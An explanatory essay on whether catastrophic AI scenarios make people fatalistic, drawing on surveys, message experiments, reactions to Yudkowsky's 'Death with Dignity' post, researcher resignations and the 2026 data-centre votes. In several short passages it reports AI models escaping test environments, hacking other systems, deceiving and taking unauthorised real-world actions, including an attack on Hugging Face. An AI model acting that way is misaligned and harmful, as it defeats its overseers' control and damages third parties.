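About 85% of people worldwide believe that climate change is happening, but many do little about it, according to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. Fatalism may be one reason. To investigate, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. They also asked people how likely they were to sign petitions or contact officials, and whether they supported policies such as regulating carbon emissions. The table paraphrases example statements from Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024).

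| Attitude | Example | Link with political action and policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | More |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to take action themselves | More |
| False hope | There is no need to worry, because nature will take care of it | Less |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect climate change, because nobody can fight Mother Nature | Less |

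Both the people who were more willing to act and those who were less willing included optimists and pessimists, so someone who thinks humanity is failing badly can still be a committed campaigner. The less willing people shared the belief that human effort was either unnecessary or useless.

The example of fatalistic doubt is flawed because people who think climate change is a natural cycle could agree, without feeling any despair, that humans can't affect it. Part of the link between fatalistic doubt and inaction may therefore come from scepticism that humans are causing climate change. A better survey item for AI doom would describe a disaster that humans are causing and can no longer stop.

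In *Learned Helplessness*, Landry and colleagues (2018) also distinguish helplessness from low self-efficacy. The term "learned helplessness" comes from experiments in which dogs that couldn't escape electric shocks eventually stopped trying, even when escape became possible. A person with low self-efficacy doubts their ability to do a particular thing, such as organising a petition, but may still be willing to try something else.

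Expecting the world to end is also much more common than giving up on it. Nearly one in three American participants in Matthew Billet's research on apocalyptic beliefs thought the world would end in their lifetime, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. People who believed that the end was near and that humans would cause it were more willing to support extreme actions, including spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law.

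When a survey does find that fatalists do less, fatalism may not be the reason. People who don't want to give up flying have a motive for deciding that nothing would help, so the inaction may come first. Something else, such as distrust of the government, may also cause both. In a hypothetical survey of 200 people, half trust the government. 40% of the trusting people sign a climate petition, compared with 10% of the distrustful ones, and fatalism makes no difference to anyone's decision. If 20 of the trusting people and 60 of the distrustful ones are fatalists, 14 of the 80 fatalists would sign (17.5%), compared with 36 of the other 120 people (30%).

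Of the 80 fatalists, 14 sign (8 who trust the government and 6 who don't), or about 18%. Of the other 120 people, 36 sign, or 30%. A pollster would find that fatalists were much less likely to sign, even though ending their fatalism would not add any signatures. Adjusting for trust would remove the difference in this example, but a real survey can adjust only for what the researchers thought to ask about. Researchers could learn more by changing people's sense of helplessness in an experiment, as Salomon and colleagues did, or by following the same people long enough to see whether they lost hope before they stopped acting.

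## Experiments and surveys on AI risk messages

Researchers have tested messages about AI catastrophe much less than messages about smoking or climate change. Most studies measured whether a message made people more worried. A few measured support for regulation, and hardly any recorded what people did afterwards. No published experiment appears to have varied only whether a message presents AI catastrophe as inevitable, so the evidence on inevitability framing is indirect.

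### What people believe after one reading

Pinker feared that exotic threats would draw worry away from real ones. Some critics of AI companies similarly fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

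People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably become less concerned about immediate harms. In one experiment, they expected those harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. In the larger follow-up, they expected the harms to matter 0.11 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

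This is good evidence that extinction headlines don't distract individual readers from AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such headlines could still affect what institutions fund and regulate. The experiments show less about fatalism, because a reader who now thinks AI is more dangerous may want to prevent the catastrophe or may have given up. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition, but their article focuses on the ratings. The five headlines are also much shorter than *AI 2027*.

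*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls taken at the start and end of an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both polls. Among these 89, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

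The median makes the change in estimates look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised theirs and none of whom lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

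The study had no comparison group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. They were already far more worried than most people. Only 70% of American voters had agreed with the same statement about global priorities in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered the first poll but couldn't be matched to the second, and they would include anyone who walked out because they found the talk absurd or unbearable.

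The study's question about risk also could not detect fatalism, because it told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who answered 90% might have thought that strict laws would cut the risk to 5%, or that nothing would cut it at all. The answers about global priorities are more informative, since a fatalist has little reason to want the world to prioritise something it cannot change. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, so there is no sign that the talk made the audience give up that evening, but there was no later follow-up on what they did.

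AI experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each a short reading. Three of the readings were warnings, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The other was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance.

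Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.85 or larger, almost three times the average effect of frightening health messages. Asking the same people twice makes a study more sensitive, but this one could still have missed an effect of ordinary size, so it doesn't show that experts are unaffected by vivid scenarios.

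The experts' written objections mostly expressed disbelief. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another was angry that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it. This resembles the acceleration response, but the expert's reason was rivalry, not a belief that nobody can stop AI.

Members of the public seem easier to worry. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested several stories about AI risks on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, each of whom read one story, and every story increased concern. In a pilot study by Wilson, after people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Because they reported their own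 change of mind straight after reading, they may have been trying to please the researcher. Still, support for regulation probably would not have increased if the explanation had made most of them fatalistic.

### Fear, hope and remedies

A master's student at Oxford came closer to testing efficacy by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a comparison group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One article described only the dangers, one stressed promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

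The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers calling the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the comparison group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, partly because they thought regulation would work better, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks.

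These results count against the idea that frightening people about AI makes them withdraw. People who read only about danger were more willing to engage with the subject than people in the comparison group. But the study measured intentions straight after reading, and the student warned that it had tested too many things. It also used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. And the danger-only article left out remedies, which is less discouraging than ruling them out.

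Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. The first round's script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants now found catastrophic risks plausible, and many were horrified.

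They did not then reject the proposed safeguards, which included government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. But some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China. Most of these men wanted a binding international agreement, though an accelerationist could use the same worry to argue for developing AI faster.

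In the EPPM's terms, the incident raised perceived threat, while the doubts about enforcement and China concerned response efficacy. But there was no comparison group, and the second script differed in other ways, for instance by including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. In the first round, people had supported the safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support.

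Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

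The team thinks this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection between an AI takeover and their own lives. They also think *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public and so is easy to dismiss. If they are right, people usually react to such a scenario with denial, and its writers should worry more about not being believed than about making readers fatalistic.

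But their method only ranks messages against one another. One theme has to come last even if all 18 messages make people more willing to act, so the test can't show whether a message about extinction is better or worse than no message. A compelling message also doesn't necessarily lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

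### Concern, powerlessness and inaction

Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. Catastrophe scenarios are unlikely to have caused most of this increase, since *AI 2027*, for example, came out after it.

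Concern about extinction is also different from expecting it, so a poll in which 73% of people are concerned does not show that 73% expect extinction. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, an American study, found that most people disagreed with "p(doom)" sentiments, such as the idea that AI will take over the world. Hoes and Gilardi's participants likewise thought AI's immediate harms were more likely than its existential ones.

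Fewer surveys ask about powerlessness, and those that do mostly ask about AI in people's own lives. In Pew Research Center's 2025 *AI in Americans' lives*, 57% of respondents said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control.

British people gave similar answers in June 2026, when Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues surveyed 2,055 adults for *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026). King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Yet 42% deliberately limited how much they used it. These percentages add up to 112, so at least 12% of British adults were limiting their use of a technology they thought they could not easily avoid.

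So some people who feel unable to avoid AI still resist it. But the most common reason for limiting use was privacy and security, and using a chatbot less does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A person who can't avoid AI at work also isn't necessarily fatalistic about extinction. Neither the American question about control nor the British one about avoiding AI covered whether governments could still change AI's course.

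Questions about regulation come closer to this. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Most of them presumably think it could do something useful. A seven-country study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, whereas they would probably support it less if worry usually led to fatalism. That is only a correlation, and it takes no effort to tell a pollster that you support regulation.

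Opposition to data centres can also grow without a rise in concern about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 Americans who were surveyed twice, about four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

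People can even believe that nobody will stop AI and still try to regulate it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal on pausing AI development: "I don't think it's going to happen." His belief had narrowed the policies he took seriously, but he was still taking part in hearings on how to oversee AI.

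Many people who do nothing about AI may simply care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in five countries whose respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. To find the fatalists, a pollster would have to ask the same person about worry, about prevention and about conduct:

| Worried about an AI catastrophe? | Thinks people could prevent it? | Has done anything about it? | Likely explanation |
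|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | Disbelief or indifference |
| Yes | Yes | No | Other priorities, or no idea how to help |
| Yes | No | No | Possibly fatalism |
| Yes | No | Yes | Acting from duty, anger or a slim hope |

Even the people in the third row might have stayed inactive if they had been more hopeful, so only an experiment could show whether losing hope stopped them from acting.

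### An experiment that would settle the matter

Suppose researchers gave people the same 20-minute story, in which AI kills everyone, and changed only the last page. In one ending, the narrator says nobody could have stopped it. In the other, the narrator says governments nearly signed a treaty, with inspections, that would have prevented it. Everyone dies in both endings, so the danger is equally severe and only its inevitability differs.

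Half the readers of each ending would then get a one-page afterword with real evidence that such a treaty could work and one suggestion for something the reader can do. Researchers would assign the endings and the afterword at random. A comparison group would read an equally long story about AI in which no catastrophe happens.

The hopeful afterword would seem out of place after "nobody could have stopped it", and some readers would not believe it. The researchers should ask readers whether they believe it, because people who write gloomy scenarios would want to know if adding one helps.

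Immediately after reading, all participants would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if companies continue unimpeded, and the chance if the major governments impose strict limits. A fatalist, at least about government action, would give the same high estimate for both.

Six weeks later, the researchers would measure hopelessness and invite all participants to send a letter to a legislator. They would also let participants donate part of a small bonus to an AI safety group, and record whether they opened a free briefing on the subject. To look for the acceleration response, they could repeat the study with computer science students, ask before and after how soon people should build human-level AI, and track who applied to AI laboratories and why.

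The letters could produce several patterns:

| Result after six weeks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Readers of the inevitable ending write fewer letters, with or without the afterword | Inevitability framing discourages action, and a hopeful page does not repair the damage |
| They write fewer letters only when there is no afterword | A believable remedy can repair the damage |
| Readers of both endings write fewer letters than the comparison group | The catastrophe itself discourages people, even when it looks preventable |
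| Readers of both endings write equally many letters, and more than the comparison group | The story prompts action, and inevitability makes little difference |

Telling these patterns apart would take a large study. Suppose 10% of people who read about the missed treaty write a letter, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8% among readers of the inevitable ending. They would need about 3,200 readers for each ending, or 6,400 in total. Testing whether the afterword closes a two-point gap would take about four times as many, roughly 26,000, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error.

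About a quarter of the participants in Salomon's energy-saving experiment did not answer the follow-up. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 34,000 people, plus the comparison group. That is fewer than the 59,440 who took part in the 63-country climate experiment. The researchers should also check whether more people drop out after reading one ending than the other, since readers who can no longer face the subject may be the most likely to ignore the second invitation.

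Telling thousands of people that nothing can save them also raises an ethical problem. Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that similar concerns have kept health researchers from testing discouraging messages. Researchers testing fatalistic messages about AI would need to screen out people at risk of serious distress, offer support to the rest, and explain at the end that they had written the scenario's inevitable ending for the experiment.

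## How readers, authors and campaigners have responded

Some writers on AI have told thousands of people something close to "nothing can save you", which researchers would hesitate to do, and readers have replied in public. These replies have no comparison group and come only from people who chose to post. Suppose 1,000 people read a frightening scenario, and 60 become discouraged while 30 start campaigning. If 3 of the discouraged readers and 15 of the campaigners post about it, anyone counting posts will conclude that campaigners are five times as common as discouraged readers, when they are half as common.

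### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post headed "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Yudkowsky thought humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. He wrote that since survival was "unattainable", people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

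This sounds like advice to give up, but he defined dignity in a way that rewards effort. He measured it by the odds of survival against extinction:

dignity gained = log₂(odds afterwards ÷ odds before)

Anyone who doubles the odds of survival earns one unit, or "bit". Raising the chance from 1% to about 2% earns one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to about 67%. Seven bits would raise a 1% chance to about 56%. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this, because he expected bad news to outweigh such gains.

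The definition gives people an achievable goal when they have lost hope of reaching the one they care about. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents it as a cure for a common failing, which is that people who think nothing has a decent chance of working often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a large technology salary on short-term pleasures.

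Measuring progress in bits, or doublings of the odds of survival, is a poor guide to where effort does most good, because a doubling adds far more percentage points near 50% than near 1%. Yudkowsky seems to have judged his own effort by percentage points. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he put the chance of survival nearer 50%, and that he was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. By his own account, then, he had himself disengaged slightly, which makes sense if one accepts his estimate.

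He also warned against two mistakes that desperate people make. One is to assume that a favourite scheme will work because everyone will die if it doesn't. He thought that people who make one such assumption tend to make more, and end up planning for a world that doesn't exist. The other is to lie or do something terrible to save the world, which he expected to fail like everything else.

A colleague of Yudkowsky's denied, in a comment he approved, that MIRI had given up on reducing the danger. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five thus gave survival at least a 30% chance, even though MIRI is known for its pessimism.

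Two years later, Duleba (2024) explained in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI had moved policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research and aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its leaders had lost confidence in technical research but turned to campaigning, which fatalists would have had no reason to do.

### Playing for the remaining chances

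Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's bleak premises for the sake of argument but found the slogan "dying with dignity" depressing. When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He proposed "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a draw that could still rescue a losing player. A good player who is far behind works out which draws would win and plans for one of them, however unlikely. Ladish thought he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy but different states of mind.

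Several commenters doubted that the two slogans would lead to the same behaviour. A Magic player can know which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who see only one way to survive may take terrible risks for it and ruin other ways they hadn't noticed. One commenter pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so the slogan could do more harm than good even if it inspired only a few rash plans.

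Ladish called this a legitimate concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo. The example isn't very reassuring, since the Japanese sect killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Ladish was more worried about people who stop looking for good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant "all your plans will fail" talk had hurt the researcher's motivation. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

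Yudkowsky's post drew more than 500 comments, and readers reacted in opposite ways. One rejected the idea with an obscenity and said that adopting dignity as a goal was emotionally equivalent to giving up. Another wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on coping. But a third said it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment, because they now realised the experts had no solution. At least two more described a similar change, and one of them spoke of radically reorienting their life.

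When asked about their plans, the third reader said they would spend four days thinking about the problem and then probably pursue it as a hobby. The post had clearly mobilised this reader, at least for a while. But the discouraged researcher already worked on alignment full time, so losing some of that person's effort could easily outweigh what a new hobbyist adds. A text's effect therefore depends on who it encourages and discourages as well as how many, because some people matter far more to the work than others.

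### Candour and morale

Yudkowsky thought writers who expect disaster should say so, even if it may demoralise people. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, and it hadn't helped. He also thought that if well-meaning people lied about how much hope there was, nobody could rely on what they said, and they couldn't coordinate when a real opportunity came.

Critics replied that candour can also do harm. One commenter expected the post to harm some readers psychologically. The commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following. He had dismissed the warning rather than lost hope, so softer wording might have kept him listening.

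Softening a warning is dishonest if it changes the estimate. A writer who believes the risk is 95% and publishes 60% is lying, whatever the motive, but could honestly write "we have a 5% chance, and this is how to improve it." It is harder to judge someone who says nothing false in public but sounds much calmer than in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused executives and senior researchers in the industry of doing this. He wrote that they choose their words in the press to sound sensible while telling colleagues that they are afraid.

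Ladish's reply shows that a writer can change the tone without changing the estimate. But some phrases themselves imply an estimate. To most people, "dying" implies that the outcome is settled. Yudkowsky also wrote of doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%". His colleague explained that the zeros were colloquial, but if the real figures were 0.2% and 0.4%, rounding them to zero would hide an improvement that would save 16 million lives on average, with 8 billion people alive. Writing "from 0.2% to 0.4%" would then be both more accurate and less discouraging.

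Publishing on April Fool's Day also made the post less candid. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is a joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" He apparently meant to give frightened readers a way to dismiss the message. But other readers argued about which parts he believed, and Ladish explained that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* warns that there may be only two years left before "humanity's fate is sealed", but tells readers to act "with urgency but not certainty". Its authors' median forecasts for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2032, and one author put the chance of its arriving by 2027 at only about 15–20%. They also told people who couldn't help immediately to prepare in case human-level AI arrives later. A reader who takes in only the first warning may still panic, but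 the authors stated their fears openly without exaggerating their confidence.

### Despair and withdrawal

Authors can also be frightened by their own scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that he had "kind of been in despair" for the past year or two. He thought that if *AI 2027* was right, the world could go from basically normal to being under the control of a superintelligence within a year or two. Even a competent government would struggle to respond in time, he thought, and the likely result was oligarchy or extinction.

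Alexander's view of the remedy is more unusual. He didn't doubt that stopping AI, the obvious response, would prevent an AI catastrophe, but he feared what else it would do. He regards preventing technological progress as historically one of the worst bets a society can make, leading to poverty and mass death. The EPPM has no obvious place for this kind of despair, since it covers only whether a remedy works and whether people can carry it out. Rogers's older theory fits better because it includes the drawbacks of protective action.

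Alexander kept working despite his despair, which shows that people can feel hopeless without disengaging. During roughly the same period, he helped write *AI 2027*, contributed to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommended path to 2040, and recommended grants to groups developing ways to monitor data centres. He calls Plan A "our best hope to do something actually good". He was promoting a plan he had helped write, so there is reason for some caution about how much it lifted his despair.

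In 2023, a content writer described on an online forum how she had become frightened of AI. She first worried that ChatGPT would take her job, then came across the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google, and a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. For a month she searched for the moderate majority of experts she assumed must exist. By the time she wrote, she was spending every free moment comparing estimates of doom. She felt unable to help because she knew only school mathematics, and she found it very hard to motivate herself to save money or look for a job she liked.

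Her loss of interest in saving is a sign of despair that critics of AI doom stories would expect. But she could hardly stop reading about the threat, whereas someone in defensive avoidance would ignore it. The experts also disagreed about whether doom was certain. Some gave humanity three years, others gave it until the late 2030s, and others saw nothing to worry about. She compared this to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors, and much of her distress came from not knowing whom to believe. She also said she was prone to anxiety and had worked herself up over other worst cases, so AI warnings may not have been the only cause. One person who replied told her that, as a content writer, she could help by explaining the subject as she learned about it.

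Another forum writer listed ways people cope with the alignment problem: some work even harder, some decide that alignment will be easy, some decide that superhuman AI will never arrive, and some walk away. The last three closely match reappraisal, denial and avoidance, the forms of fear control that psychologists describe. The list is one person's impression. People who walk away rarely come back to post about it, so public records probably undercount them more than any other group.

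### Readers who took action

*AI 2027* recommended fellowships for readers who wanted to move into AI policy or safety research, and suggested that others donate, talk to friends and family, or join a college AI safety club. Below the advice, a volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, described doing much of this alongside an unrelated day job. The volunteer had lobbied state and federal officials, held a protest and built up a local chapter. Staff at a congressional representative's office had told the volunteer that repeated calls and emails had made the office more aware of AI risk.

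This is good evidence that an ordinary person can get a legislator's attention. It is weaker evidence of *AI 2027*'s influence, because the volunteer did not credit the scenario with starting any of it. People already campaigning are also more likely than others to read advice on what to do about AI.

The career advice charity 80,000 Hours made a 40-minute film about the scenario, partly for people considering work on AI risk, and announced it in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. The charity's newsletter has a large potential audience of more than 500,000 subscribers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people changed careers, and someone who did so after watching the film might have been planning to anyway.

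### Warnings from inside the companies

Coxon resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His public resignation statement, reprinted in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He was frightened but not fatalistic. He was optimistic that people could coordinate, and he urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down.

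In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that two researchers still at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote in a post included in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. A Bloomberg report in The National, *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), described Coxon's statement as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry.

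In his statement, Coxon pointed to the progress he and his colleagues had seen and to a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but did not mention *AI 2027* or any other scenario. Models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including that attack. Coxon thought such "warning shots" had made it easier for American laboratories to agree to slow down. Marks also cited models that had hacked their way out of test environments.

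High estimates of the danger can't easily explain why the warnings came when they did, because researchers had given odds like Hubinger's before. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI at 10%, though the survey covered different people. The hacking was new, and it explains the timing better than any story does. Scenarios may still have contributed indirectly, since people who have read about an AI system escaping may take a real escape more seriously, but nobody has tested this.

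### Voters and data centres

Americans responded to AI on a much larger scale in the November 2026 elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, went against the industry. Exit polls also found that big majorities opposed having data centres in their own communities, CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

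Merchant (2026) recalls in *A generative election* that a year or two before the vote, nearly everyone assumed data centres would keep spreading. The day after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Voters had cast doubt on an expansion that many people had treated as inevitable.

AI's effect on the races for Congress, which Democrats won by wide margins, is less clear. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living,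 according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Hashim's reading seems safer, because people can call an issue a major factor even if they would have voted the same way without it.

Campaign spending shows a similar pattern. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million on AI-related campaigns. Of this, $44.4 million came from groups that wanted tighter control of AI or its data centres, and $27.9 million came from groups allied with the industry. The main industry group, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The campaign for regulation was well funded, but these figures don't show how many people joined it, since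 a few rich donors can supply most of a super PAC's money.

Fear of extinction probably explains little of the vote on data centres. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centres had been rising even though people had not become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. A data centre is also unusually easy to act against, because residents know where it would go, a ballot measure can stop it, and each person only has to vote once. Residents who are sure they can block a data centre nearby may still think that nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe. A company refused permission in one town can also try to build in another.

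The elections therefore show that many Americans who dislike what AI companies are doing have not resigned themselves to it. People who believed the doom stories provide better evidence about the effects of those stories. MIRI turned to campaigning, Alexander kept working while in despair, and at least three readers of "Death with Dignity" said that it had motivated them, so belief in a very high risk does not always stop people from acting. But nobody has counted the readers who gave up. Groups such as PauseAI could learn more by asking new members what they had read before joining, although this would miss everyone who read the same thing and did not join.

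## From "it will be built anyway" to building it faster

Some people who fear AI respond by going to work on it. They often rely on the replaceability argument, which assumes that if one person declines to build AI, somebody else will do the same work:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever I do.
2. So if I stay out, I change nothing.
3. If I take part, I can make AI safer, or at least share in the gains.
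4. So I should take part.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is about whether people will build AI, not whether catastrophe will follow. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer can accept that step as easily as someone who expects extinction. A scenario that convinces a reader that AI will kill everyone, whoever builds it, gives that reader less reason to join, because nothing can make the AI safer and nobody will enjoy the gains for long. A scenario supports the argument only if it persuades readers that nobody can stop AI from being built.

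The second step doesn't follow from the first. One more well-funded company may attract investors to the field and give its rivals a reason to hurry. So even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, it may arrive sooner, or in a more dangerous form, because of what one developer did. The Idle Argument contains a similar mistake, since a patient who is certain to recover may recover only because a doctor treated them.

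People who say they build AI because it is coming anyway can have different attitudes. Careful joiners want AI to be safer than it would be in other hands. Resigned joiners expect to have no influence, and take the salary or the chance to watch from up close because staying out seems pointless. Enthusiasts also say that nobody can stop AI, but they welcome it. One test is whether they would stop if everyone else did. Careful joiners should say yes, at least until AI was safer, and resigned joiners would no longer have an excuse to continue. Enthusiasts would say no, because inevitability was not their main reason for building it.

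### When a careful developer lowers the risk

Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to join the race to build the most advanced AI. If it joins, its rivals face more competition, but its safety methods spread, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. If it stays out, its rivals may race just as hard and with less care, which makes the chance 30%. But they would also face less competition and could agree on limits more easily, so they may instead slow down and use the time to make AI safer, which makes the chance 15%.

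Joining therefore cuts the risk by 5 percentage points if the race is certain, but adds 10 points if staying out would have slowed the others. The company doesn't know which is true. If *p* is the probability that the others will race regardless, then:

risk if the company stays out = 30% × *p* + 15% × (1 − *p*)

| Probability that the others race regardless | Risk if the company joins | Risk if it stays out |
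|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 30% |
| 80% | 25% | 27% |
| 67% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 18% |

A company should join the race only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the race will go on without it. A company that is 60% sure should stay out, even though it thinks the race will probably continue anyway, because joining does more harm if the company is wrong than good if it is right.

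The probability at which joining starts to make sense depends on how much the company would reduce the risk. If its care cut the risk by only 1 percentage point instead of 5, the risk after joining would be 29%, and the company would have to be about 93% sure the race would happen anyway before joining made sense. If its care made no difference, joining would never lower the risk. Founders who overrate their own carefulness will therefore join too readily.

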